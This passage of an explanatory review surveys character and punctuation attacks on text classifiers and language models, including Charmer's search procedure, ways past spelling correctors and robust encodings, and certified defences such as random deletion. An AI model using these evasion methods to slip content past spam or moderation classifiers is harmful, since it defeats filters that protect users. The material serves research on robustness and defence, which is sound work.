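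QQP and WANLI are therefore better tests of the attack, because a stray comma rarely changes whether two questions mean the same thing and only occasionally changes whether one sentence entails another. On those tasks, at least one insertion fooled the classifier for 47% to 80% of texts, and the best guess did so for 8% to 15%.

### Must enough insertions always succeed?

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that an attacker who inserts enough marks will eventually fool any text model. Let N be the greatest number of tokens the model can read. With k different marks and N insertions there are at least kᴺ candidate texts. If p is the highest probability that any one of them fails, then

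P(at least one succeeds) ≥ 1 − p^(kᴺ)

and the right-hand side approaches 1 as k grows.

The formula multiplies the candidates' probabilities of failure, which is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose each of 363 candidates has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97% if they are independent, but only 1% if they all succeed or fail together. Real candidates are nearly identical texts sent to the same model, so their results are bound to be related.

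A classifier that deletes all punctuation before classifying the text is a simple counterexample. Every candidate gives it the same words, so if one fails, they all do. The proof excludes this case only by assuming that every candidate has some chance of success.

The number of insertions is also unreasonable. If the attacker puts N marks in front of the text, they fill the entire input and the classifier receives none of the words. This might well change its answer, but the edit would not be subtle.

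A second argument, from Wang and colleagues, is that inserting a comma disturbs far more of the input than misspelling a word does, because the comma moves every later token one place along. But this shift can't be the main explanation for why punctuation edits work. Replacing one mark with another moves no tokens, yet for three quarters of CoLA sentences at least one replacement changed ELECTRA's answer. Misspellings also move the later tokens, since a subword tokenizer usually turns a misspelled word from one token into two or three.

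### What parsers learn from commas

More likely, models learn to use punctuation as a guide to sentence structure because it is a reliable one in edited text. Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) tested this in *Nightmare at test time* with dependency parsers, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which. They either removed the commas and full stops from newspaper sentences or added more at random, then scored each parser by the share of words it attached to the right word with the right label.

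| Parser | Type | Original text | No punctuation | 10% commas, 10% full stops added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUParser | neural | 91.8% | 86.9% | 79.4% |
| KGraphs | neural | 91.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Stanford | neural | 87.0% | 81.6% | 68.8% |
| TurboParser | older | 89.4% | 85.2% | 80.2% |
| MaltParser | older | 85.8% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| UUParser trained without punctuation | neural | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

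Without punctuation, UUParser's error rate rose by 60%, from 8.2% to 13.1%. The error rates of the two older parsers rose by 37% and 40%. The more accurate neural parsers had apparently gained some of their advantage by relying more on commas and full stops. Stronger regularisation, a standard way of discouraging a model from depending too much on any one feature, hardly helped.

The last row shows that the words alone contain most of the information a parser needs. A parser trained without punctuation scored only two points lower on the original text, and no change of punctuation could affect it. At the lowest rate of added marks, one comma and one full stop per hundred words, the ordinary UUParser was still ahead of it with 90.1%, so Søgaard and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that it beat the ordinary parsers in every test with unusual punctuation. On real informal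 writing, the parser trained without punctuation beat all five ordinary ones on user reviews and football discussions, but not on Yahoo answers or Twitter posts.

At the lowest insertion rate, random marks lowered UUParser's score by less than two points. Most insertions probably do nothing to a classifier either, and Wang and colleagues' attack works because it can select from hundreds of them.

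The same distinction helps reconcile two findings on entailment. Ek, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *How does Punctuation Affect Neural Models in Natural Language Inference*, found that BERT correctly ignored punctuation changes that didn't affect meaning, whereas older recurrent models were sensitive to them. Yet Wang and colleagues could change the answers of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both close relatives of BERT, on most WANLI pairs. A model can ignore nearly all irrelevant marks and still be fooled by one of 1,161 candidates. Ek and colleagues also found that none of their models responded properly when a punctuation change did alter the meaning, so ignoring punctuation doesn't prove that a model understands it.

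### Full stops as storage

Larger language models may use punctuation to store information about earlier text, as well as to mark boundaries. A language model computes a vector for each token at every layer, and each vector can draw on the tokens before it. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the earlier text a single token's vector contains by training a copy of the model to reconstruct that text from the vector alone. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the reconstruction worked best from punctuation marks and words such as "the", and worst from nouns.

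Razzhigaev and colleagues then removed the punctuation from test questions. Four models lost between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and between 2.9 and 5.1 points on BABILong, where the model has to find a few facts scattered through a long text. The BABILong losses are consistent with models storing context in punctuation tokens. But the study did not include a comparison with removing an equal number of randomly chosen words, and text without any punctuation is also unlike most of what these models were trained on.

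Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened inside the model instead. They trained three small models on puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", then set the vectors of the full stops and the question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, those tokens were necessary at that layer. They also set every vector except those of the punctuation to zero, and counted the punctuation as sufficient if accuracy held up.

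Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of twelve layers in GPT-2, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and no layers in Gemma. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is by far the smallest and oldest of the three, so its results may not apply to newer models.

Even the GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks. Its question mark is the last token of the prompt, and in a model that reads from left to right, only the last token can draw on the whole text. Any other token in that position would probably also have been necessary and sufficient in the later layers. The full stops are more informative because they come in the middle of the prompt. Setting their vectors to zero in the first five layers severely reduced accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the vector of the first full stop with the one from a different puzzle. When they did this at the fourth layer, the DeepSeek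 model answered according to the other puzzle about 60% of the time, up from about 20% at earlier layers. The full stop seems to have carried a summary of the sentence before it.

If that is how a model uses full stops, an extra one in the middle of a sentence might make it summarise the sentence too early. This would explain the missing triceratops well, but nobody has tested this explanation on the classifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked.

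Some evidence also suggests that punctuation has no special role. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced the punctuation before a target word with line breaks and measured how much the model's probability for that word fell. As a control, which the removal experiments lacked, they replaced the same number of content words instead. They tested windows of 20 or 21 different lengths. Replacing punctuation lowered the probability more than replacing content words at none of the lengths for GPT-2 or OPT, and at only one for Llama. For OPT, replacing prepositions did so at 16 of 21 lengths.

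The measurements suggest that a typical comma affects these models less than a typical noun does. But they were noisy, with some estimates differing by a factor of two between identical runs, and a line break is itself a kind of punctuation. In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted extra commas at places resembling clause boundaries, and this hurt the model's predictions less than inserting random content words did. An attacker would presumably insert commas where they suggest a boundary that isn't there instead.

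Training models to restore punctuation may not teach them to use it more intelligently. Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, trained T5, GPT-2 and BERT further to restore missing punctuation and capital letters in news articles. The models improved at this by 10 to 16 points, but on tasks that depend on sentence structure or meaning they improved in only nine of 51 cases. Their CoLA scores fell by 6 to 8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had learned local patterns of where marks usually go. The additional training itself may have caused some of the decline, because T5 also got worse when they trained it on the same articles without the punctuation task.

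### Deleting or repairing the marks

The surest defence is to remove punctuation before the text reaches the classifier, as in the last row of the parser table. None of the four operations would then have any effect. Formento and colleagues found that this lowered BERT's accuracy only slightly on film reviews and entailment. Accuracy might fall further on CoLA, where the comma after "my father" is part of the evidence for whether the sentence is grammatical.

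Wang and colleagues tried to repair the punctuation rather than remove it. Before classification, they ran each altered sentence through an 11-billion-parameter text-editing language model to restore the original. The success rate of the best-guess insertion on CoLA fell from 67.4% to 23.4% for one classifier and from 28.8% to 20.8% for the other. Running a model of that size on every incoming message would take far more computation than running the classifier it protects.

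They also tried adversarial training against moved punctuation marks. Averaged over the three tasks, the share of texts whose label could be changed by moving a mark fell from 56% to 45%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text.

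## Spelling correctors, and Charmer, the attack that got past them

Removing punctuation does not correct swapped, missing or extra letters. Gao and colleagues' autocorrector repaired many of those, though it struggled with deletions. Two defences from 2019 and 2020 did much better, and for a few years they made character attacks look mostly solved. One guesses which word the writer meant, and the other gives a word and its likely typos the same code, so the classifier receives the same input either way.

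### Guessing the intended word

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The model reads the whole sentence and replaces each word with the one the writer probably intended. In the paper's example, a sentiment classifier labels a line from a favourable film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", as positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" or "downbeat" to "dwnbeat" makes the label negative. The word-recognition model restores the original word in both cases, and the label returns to positive.

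The recogniser receives each word's first letter, its last letter, and the letters in between without their order. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" are therefore the same input, so swapping inner letters can't affect the prediction. When a letter is missing, the recogniser can also use the surrounding words. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews full of random typos until it could predict the original words.

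The recogniser's vocabulary held only 10,000 words, so it sometimes output "unknown". It could then pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews, or substitute the word "a", which carries no sentiment. The researchers tested each of these three versions with BERT on single-sentence film reviews, against an attacker who tried every permitted edit. The last column gives the share of all words, misspelled or not, that each corrector got wrong in a separate test on reviews full of typos.

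| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% | |
| After the Deadline (a free spelling checker) | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser as backup | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% |

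The version that corrected the most words did not protect the classifier best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. If an attacker tries 50 misspellings of "beautiful", and the recogniser returns "beautiful" for 45 of them and "bountiful" for the other five, the sensitivity is two outputs out of 50, or 4%. An attacker needs only one harmful output, so a corrector that makes the same harmless mistake every time can be safer than one that makes fewer but more varied mistakes. Sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on unchanged, 14.7% when it used the backup and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a".

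The same reasoning explains why BERT did worse under attack than a small LSTM, an older kind of model, that read whole words. The LSTM was much less accurate than BERT on clean reviews, at 79.2%, but got 58.6% right after one edit, compared with BERT's 45.8%. Most misspellings of a word gave the LSTM the same unknown token, whereas almost every misspelling gave BERT a different set of fragments, and the attacker could choose the most damaging set.

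Replacing unknown words with "a" works less well when names matter. When BERT had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, on a sample of 200 pairs, this defence lowered its accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names. After an attack with two edits, however, accuracy was 82.5% with the defence and 31% without it.

### One code for a word and its typos

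Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, tested this kind of corrector against an attacker who could put one typo in every word. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 35.3%. Their own defence passes only codes to the classifier, without trying to recover the intended words. It sorts the 100,000 most common English words into groups and assigns each group a single code. A typo gets the code of the most common word it could have come from.

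They explain the grouping with five words: "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". The typo "aut" could come from "at" (with a u inserted) or from "aunt" (with the n deleted). If those two words have different codes, "aut" must have the wrong code for one of them, and an attacker can use it to change what the classifier receives. Putting all five words in one group removes the problem, but then the classifier can't tell "at" from "about". A compromise is to put "at" with "aunt" and "about" with "abrupt". The rare word "abet" shares typos with both groups, so it remains vulnerable in either one.

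Jones and colleagues call the two competing aims stability and fidelity. If ρ(w) is how common word w is, and B(w) is the set of codes an attacker can produce by misspelling it, the stability of a grouping C is

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

This is highest when each word and all its typos share one code. Fidelity, Fid(C), is lower the more often common words share a code with each other. The algorithm starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most improves

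γ · Fid(C) + (1 − γ) · Stab(C)

until no merger helps. They set γ to 0.3, which worked best on film reviews. To make the codes usable by BERT, they represent each group by its most common word. In the small example, "my aunt was abrupt" would reach BERT as "my at was about". BERT then trains on text in this form and learns what it can from it.

Using codes lets the researchers measure the worst case exactly. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million permitted misspellings, and an average film-review sentence has about 10⁹⁷, far too many to test. But in 66% of those sentences every permitted misspelling leads to the same sequence of codes, and most of the others have only a few possible sequences, so the researchers can run the classifier on every sequence.

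The table shows averages over the six tasks. The attack on the first three systems was a limited search, so a better attack might have lowered their accuracy further. The figures for the encodings cover every permitted misspelling.

| System | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
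| BERT with the most stable encodings | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The balanced encodings lower accuracy on clean text by 10 points, and by 15 on the MultiNLI entailment task, where small words matter a lot. In return, accuracy falls only about five more points under misspellings that would have ruined an ordinary classifier.

Both teams required the attacker to keep the first and last letters of each word, and any new characters had to be letters. Pruthi and colleagues also protected very common words and words of fewer than four letters. In their small check, readers found the sentiment unchanged in 48 of 50 altered reviews. The rules came from psychological research on reading scrambled words, but spammers and commenters have no reason to follow them.

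### Charmer's notation for a single edit

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed Charmer, their 2024 attack, to consider any character at any place in the text. Insertions, deletions and replacements are awkward to search together because two of them change the text's length. Charmer avoids this by first expanding the text with a placeholder before, between and after the characters. "Hello" becomes

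·H·e·l·l·o·

A text of length L now has 2L + 1 positions. The attacker changes one of them and then contracts the text by removing the remaining placeholders.

| Change | Expanded text | After contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to another letter (position 4) | ·H·a·l·l·o· | Hallo |
| Letter to placeholder (position 6) | ·H·e···l·o· | Helo |
| Placeholder to letter (position 11) | ·H·e·l·l·oo | Helloo |

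If φ expands a text and ψ contracts it, then every text S′ at an edit distance of 1 from S has the form

S′ = ψ(φ(S) with position i set to c)

for some position i and some c that is either a character or the placeholder. Different choices can give the same result, since deleting either l from "Hello" leaves "Helo".

### Ranking the positions, then choosing the edit

Charmer needs score access. It measures how close the classifier is to an error with

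loss = (highest score among the wrong labels) − (score of the correct label)

which is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when the label is about to change. Each round has two stages:

1. Put a test character, normally a space, in each of the 2L + 1 positions in turn. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead. Query the classifier each time and keep the 20 positions with the highest loss.
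2. At each of those positions, try every character in the alphabet, as well as the placeholder. Keep the edit with the highest loss.

If the label is now wrong, the attack stops. Otherwise it ranks all the positions again in the edited text and starts another round. Re-ranking matters because breaking one word can make another more important, as in the review that called its cast "wonderful" and its script "superb". The attack can make up to 10 edits, or 20 for news items.

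Suppose a text has 100 characters and 20 words, about the length of an average sentence in SST-2, the film-review dataset used here, and the alphabet has 68 characters. The table shows how many queries each attack needs for the first edit. Charmer-Fast is a version of Charmer that uses fewer queries by keeping only the best position. The DeepWordBug row is for TextAttack's version, which tries four misspellings per word.

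| Search | Queries to rank | Queries to choose an edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible single edit | 0 | 201 × 69 = 13,869 | 13,869 |
| Charmer | 201 | 20 × 69 = 1,380 | 1,581 |
| Charmer-Fast | 201 | 1 × 69 = 69 | 270 |
| DeepWordBug | 21 | 4 | 25 |

Charmer uses about a ninth as many queries as an exhaustive search but more than 60 times as many as DeepWordBug. The gap widens with each further edit, because DeepWordBug ranks the words only once and then needs four queries per word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call Charmer efficient, and on their hardware it was, because a graphics processor can run many queries at once. It took 1.27 seconds per SST-2 text, compared with 0.22 for DeepWordBug. Charmer would be harder to use against a service that charged for queries or limited them. Its first edit alone would exceed the 1,000 queries that Chen and colleagues allowed for a whole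 attack, while Charmer-Fast could make three edits within that limit.

### Results on BERT and Llama 2

The next table compares success rates against BERT, with the average edit distance in brackets. On the three tasks that use pairs of texts (MultiNLI, QNLI and RTE), the attacker could edit only one text in each pair.

| Dataset | DeepWordBug | Charmer-Fast | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 81.4% (3.7) | 100% (1.7) | 100% (1.5) |
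| AG's News (topics) | 60.5% (11.8) | 95.9% (4.9) | 98.5% (3.7) |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 84.9% (2.3) | 100% (1.2) | 100% (1.1) |
| QNLI (question answering) | 71.6% (4.5) | 94.7% (2.2) | 97.7% (1.9) |
| RTE (entailment) | 65.7% (1.6) | 89.6% (1.4) | 97.0% (1.6) |

Charmer fooled BERT on every SST-2 review that BERT had classified correctly, usually by editing one or two characters. DeepWordBug failed on nearly a fifth of them, though it made more than twice as many edits when it succeeded. Charmer-Fast did almost as well as the full version, which suggests that finding the right place in the text matters more than testing 20 places thoroughly.

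DeepWordBug picks its misspellings at random, so its results show what a low-effort attack can achieve, whereas Charmer's come closer to showing how fragile BERT is. Charmer's adversarial examples succeeded considerably less often when Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried them on a different model.

The entailment results need some caution. Charmer averaged 1.1 edits on MultiNLI, but even one freely chosen character can turn a word into another, as when "awful" becomes "lawful", and change the correct answer. A classifier that changes its label may then be right. The main results measure similarity by edit distance and automatic scores, not readers' judgments. These scores averaged 0.85 on MultiNLI and 0.90 on SST-2, so they can't rule out edits that change the correct answer.

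Llama 2 is a large language model that Meta released in 2023. To use its 7-billion-parameter chat version as a classifier, the researchers placed instructions around each text and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels as the next token. They used Charmer-Fast because each query was slow. They also masked each token in turn to find the most important ones, then ranked only the character positions inside those.

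| Dataset | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Charmer-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.8% (5.2) | 85.8% (20.9) | 95.5% (2.6) |
| QNLI | 49.9% (3.9) | 64.0% (18.0) | 93.5% (2.4) |
| RTE | 51.0% (2.7) | 86.4% (8.9) | 97.1% (1.7) |

On SST-2, DeepWordBug's success rate was 81% against BERT and 51% against Llama 2, which on its own would suggest that Llama 2 is much more robust. But Charmer-Fast's success rate fell only from 100% to 95%, with about one more edit needed on average. Llama 2 is apparently more robust than BERT to typical misspellings, but not to the worst ones.

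### Dropping the rules one at a time

To test the two defences, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a word recogniser and a BERT model with robust encodings, then combined the earlier teams' restrictions into five rules for the attacker. They ran Charmer with all five, then dropped one rule at a time and kept the other four. The table shows Charmer's success rate on SST-2.

| Rules in force | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
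|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| All except "edit only with lowercase English letters" | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| All except "leave the first character alone" | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| All except "leave the last character alone" | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| All except "leave words under four characters alone" | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| All except "don't edit the same word twice" | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

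With all five rules in force, the encodings were almost unbeatable, and accuracy stayed at about 83%. Dropping the rule about lowercase letters, so that edits could use spaces, punctuation, digits and capitals, cut accuracy to less than 2%.

The design of the encodings probably explains this collapse. If a string isn't a permitted typo of any listed word, Jones and colleagues replace it with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. No permitted typo contains an ampersand, so "awf&ul" would reach the classifier as a blank. An attacker who can insert such a character can blank out any word, as DeepWordBug did with misspellings against the LSTMs of 2018. Inserting a space instead splits "awful" into "aw" and "ful", which the encodings treat as separate words.

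The word recogniser did badly even under the rules. Charmer's attacks on it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 97% against BERT without any defence. Only the encodings were really effective under the rules, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that these defences all were. Pruthi and colleagues had reported much better results for the recogniser, largely because their attacks stopped at two edits, while Charmer could make up to ten. With no rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.3 edits against the recogniser, slightly fewer than the 1.5 it needed against unprotected BERT.

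Whether the comparison is fair depends on which rule is meant. There are good reasons to protect first letters. Rayner and colleagues found that swaps at the start of a word slow readers most, and adding a first letter can turn "awful" into "lawful". Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attacker may accept losing the meaning of one word if the sentence still makes sense as a whole. That argument holds for a long text, but not when the sentence depends on that word.

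No such argument supports the lowercase rule. Readers have little trouble with "withou't", and before the word recogniser appeared, TextBugger had fooled commercial services by inserting spaces. Banning apostrophes and spaces made the defences look better without making the texts easier to read.

Jones and colleagues claimed only what they had proved. Their 71.3% covers a stated family of typos, and a defender could use their method to define a larger one. Removing stray symbols before the encoding step would probably handle cases like "awf&ul" with little downside. Covering changes to first letters would be harder, because many more words would then share typos and the groups would have to grow. Inserted spaces are the hardest case, since an encoder that handles one word at a time cannot rejoin the two halves of a split word. These experiments did not test an improved version against Charmer,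 so the results rule out only the two defences as published.

### Training on the strongest edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues think adversarial training is more promising. They trained BERT on SST-2 with TRADES, which penalises the model for giving different predictions for a text and its altered version. They used Charmer to make the altered versions, with one edit in each. For comparison, they also trained models with TextGrad, the gradient-based word-substitution attack by Hou and colleagues. The results are averages over five training runs, except those for ordinary BERT.

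| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Charmer's success, one edit | TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| On Charmer's edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| On TextGrad's substitutions | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on Charmer's edits lowered accuracy on clean reviews by five points but raised accuracy after one worst-case edit from about 33% to about 69%. Earlier attempts had achieved far less. Pruthi and colleagues' adversarial training raised accuracy after one edit by about a point, and Formento and colleagues' raised accuracy against inserted punctuation by six or seven. One likely reason is that Charmer searched for new worst-case edits as the model changed, whereas Formento and colleagues added a fixed set of altered reviews. Pruthi and colleagues also updated their examples, but picked them at random from those that fooled the model.

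This training did not protect against synonyms, and training on word substitutions made BERT slightly more vulnerable to character edits. The test also allowed only one edit, while an unrestricted attacker could make up to ten, so the 20% success rate can't be compared with the 100% in the previous table.

Searching for Charmer's edits during training is slow. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster method called LEAF. It tries a space in 50 random positions, picks the most damaging position, and tries 50 random characters there, making 100 attempts regardless of the text's length. Preparing 128 texts took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 for Charmer, and models trained with the two methods were about equally robust.

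CLIP is a model that turns images and captions into comparable vectors. It can also classify text by checking which label's description has the most similar vector. Training CLIP with LEAF kept the vector of each edited caption close to the one the original model gave the unedited caption. This raised accuracy on AG's News after one edit from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random edits alone, which requires no search, produced about half of that gain.

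The method worked properly only with a new rule banning edits that create another English word. Without the rule, the training also taught CLIP to treat different words as equivalent, and its accuracy at recognising images fell from 74.7% before the text training to 65.5%.

### Proofs that cover every edit

The word recogniser withstood the attacks its designers tried but failed against a better one. A proof of robustness avoids this problem because it covers every text within a given edit distance, including texts no attacker has thought of. A text's certified radius is the largest edit distance for which researchers can prove robustness.

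A defender could test every possible single-character edit of a text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, counted up to 33,742 single-edit versions of an SST-2 sentence and up to 85,686 of a news item. Testing them all on a small classifier took between 2 and 30 seconds per text. They could not finish the same test for two edits because there were too many versions.

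The most successful alternative is random deletion, which *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) developed for malware detection. The defender makes many copies of the input, deletes most of each copy at random, classifies what remains, and takes a majority vote. The proof of robustness covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions, even though the defender only deletes. Suppose an attacker replaces two words in a message and the defender deletes each word with probability 0.9. Both replaced words disappear in 0.9² = 81% of the copies, and the text left in those copies could have come from the original message. The attacker can therefore influence at most 19% of the votes.

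In general, r edits can influence at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes, where p is the deletion rate. Each of those votes could move from the winning label to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe as long as

1 − pʳ ≤ (winner's share − runner-up's share) / 2

If the vote is 95% to 5% and p is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.45, and the guarantee covers five edits. Even a unanimous vote guarantees only six. A larger guarantee requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves the classifier less text to work with. Malware files are so long that losing more of the file hardly matters. Huang and colleagues proved that their detector gave the correct answer for 91% of files whatever an attacker did to any 128 bytes. With an ordinary majority vote, a guarantee that large means deleting about 99.5% of the file. The proof took on the order of 1,000 runs of the detector per file, whereas checking every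 possibility would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to text, with RoBERTa as the classifier. Here, one edit means inserting, deleting or replacing a whole word.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, protected model | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
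| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

A guarantee of six words covers any misspelling of any six words, using any characters, so Charmer can't get around it by breaking rules about which edits are allowed. Splitting a word with a space counts as two edits, because it replaces one word and inserts another. DeepWordBug, which can alter more words than the guarantee covers, also did less damage to the protected models. On the spam emails, the protected model was 94.3% accurate under this attack, compared with 80.2% for the ordinary model. The comparison may slightly overstate the defence's benefit, because the protected model was slow and attacks that took longer than ten minutes counted as failures.

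The defense reduces accuracy only slightly, but it takes a lot of computation. Each prediction uses 1,000 runs of RoBERTa, and calculating the guarantee takes another 4,000. An email provider would find that hard to justify for every message. The guarantee also holds with only 95% confidence, because the defender samples the possible deletions instead of checking them all.

The same deletion rate doesn't suit every text. Deleting 95% of a 400-word article leaves about 20 words, but deleting 95% of a news summary might leave two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, made the rate depend on length:

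deletion rate = max(minimum rate, 1 − k / number of words)

so that about k words remain in any long text. With k = 20, the rate is 80% for 100 words and 95% for 400. The proof becomes harder, because an attacker who inserts a word now also changes the deletion rate. On four datasets the new method increased the average guarantee by more than 50%, with a loss of at most two points of accuracy compared with the earlier methods. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude, counts the number of different texts that the guarantee covers. Each additional word edit multiplies that number by roughly a million, so it amounts to about five more words.

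Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher proposed LipsLev, which works on characters and needs only one run of the classifier. It finds an upper limit, G, on how much one character edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by g, the classifier is safe for at least g / G edits, rounded down. With a lead of 2.3 and G equal to 1, one or two edits can't change the label. To find G, the researchers calculate how much each layer of the model can amplify a change and multiply the results. They also build the model so that G can't exceed 1.

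This restriction lowers accuracy. On SST-2, the same type of model reached 86% to 89% accuracy with ordinary training but at most about 70% with LipsLev. On AG's News, accuracy was 74.8%. LipsLev could prove that 38.8% of the news items would keep their correct label after any one-character edit, and 13.9% after any two. The first figure understates the model's robustness, since testing every possible one-character edit showed that 62% of the items were safe. Long texts were easier to certify, as they were for CERT-ED. In a sample of 50 long news articles, LipsLev proved 91% safe for one edit and 75% for two, with an accuracy of 98%.

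So far LipsLev works only for small convolutional models that read single characters. It can't handle subword tokenizers, where one edit may change several tokens, or transformers such as BERT and Llama 2, whose response to a small change has no fixed limit. CERT-ED avoids both problems by treating the classifier as a black box. For at least half of the items in AG's News, its guarantee covered changes of two words, which is enough to cover any single character edit, including an added or deleted space. CERT-ED therefore proves more than LipsLev on this dataset, with much higher accuracy, but it needs thousands of times as many runs of the classifier.

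Both kinds of proof cover all edits within the stated distance, including those that change the meaning. If a classifier has a one-word guarantee for "the film was good", it must give the same label to "the film was not good". Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *CERT-ED* that sentiment can depend on a single adjective. The film reviews had the largest loss of accuracy and, for their length, the smallest guarantee. A large guarantee makes sense for a spam email full of sales talk, which remains spam after someone changes six words, but for a short review it would mean that the classifier was ignoring words that can decide the sentiment.

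## Large language models as the classifier, 2025 and 2026

A large language model can classify text without training for the task. The operator writes an instruction, called a prompt, such as "Is this message spam? Answer yes or no", adds the message, and uses the reply as the label. Charmer fooled Llama 2 with two or three character edits, and TinyAttack's restyled letters lowered the scores of newer models. Yet newer models can understand text so garbled that people struggle to read it, so it is hard to explain why a few typos would fool them.

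### Solving scrambled maths problems

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, measured this tolerance with GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The answers are whole numbers, so guessing hardly ever works. The researchers damaged the problems in three ways:

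- **Typos.** Each selected word gets four edits in a row: a deleted letter, a substituted character, a swap of two neighbours and an inserted letter.
- **Shuffling.** All the letters of each selected word go into a random order.
- **Invisible characters.** One, two or three variation selectors follow every visible character. These are Unicode codes that normally choose between forms of a character and have no shape of their own.

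The typos and shuffles affected 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of words with at least three letters and left the numbers unchanged. The models were DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner (two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1), Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and eight sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off.

| Model | Clean | 30% typos | 100% typos | 100% shuffled | 1 invisible | 3 invisible |
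|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.5 | 56.3 | 4.7 | 26.6 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

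DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90% of the problems with every eligible word scrambled, so that "takes" became something like "tskea". Typos did far more harm, lowering the same model's score by 20 points even at the lowest level. A shuffled word still contains all its letters, whereas the typos remove some and replace others. When the researchers applied the four kinds of typo separately, deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, the same order that Gao and colleagues found with their autocorrector in 2018.

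The text of the paper gives Qwen3-30B's score with three invisible characters as 57.5%. But the paper's full results list 57.5% as the reasoning mode's score with one invisible character, and 2.2% as the score with three.

These figures don't directly indicate classification accuracy. A model can often get the sentiment of a review from a few surviving words, while the answer to a maths problem may depend on a single "half" or "each". But GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make garbled versions easier to reconstruct.

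### Why the damage doesn't stop them

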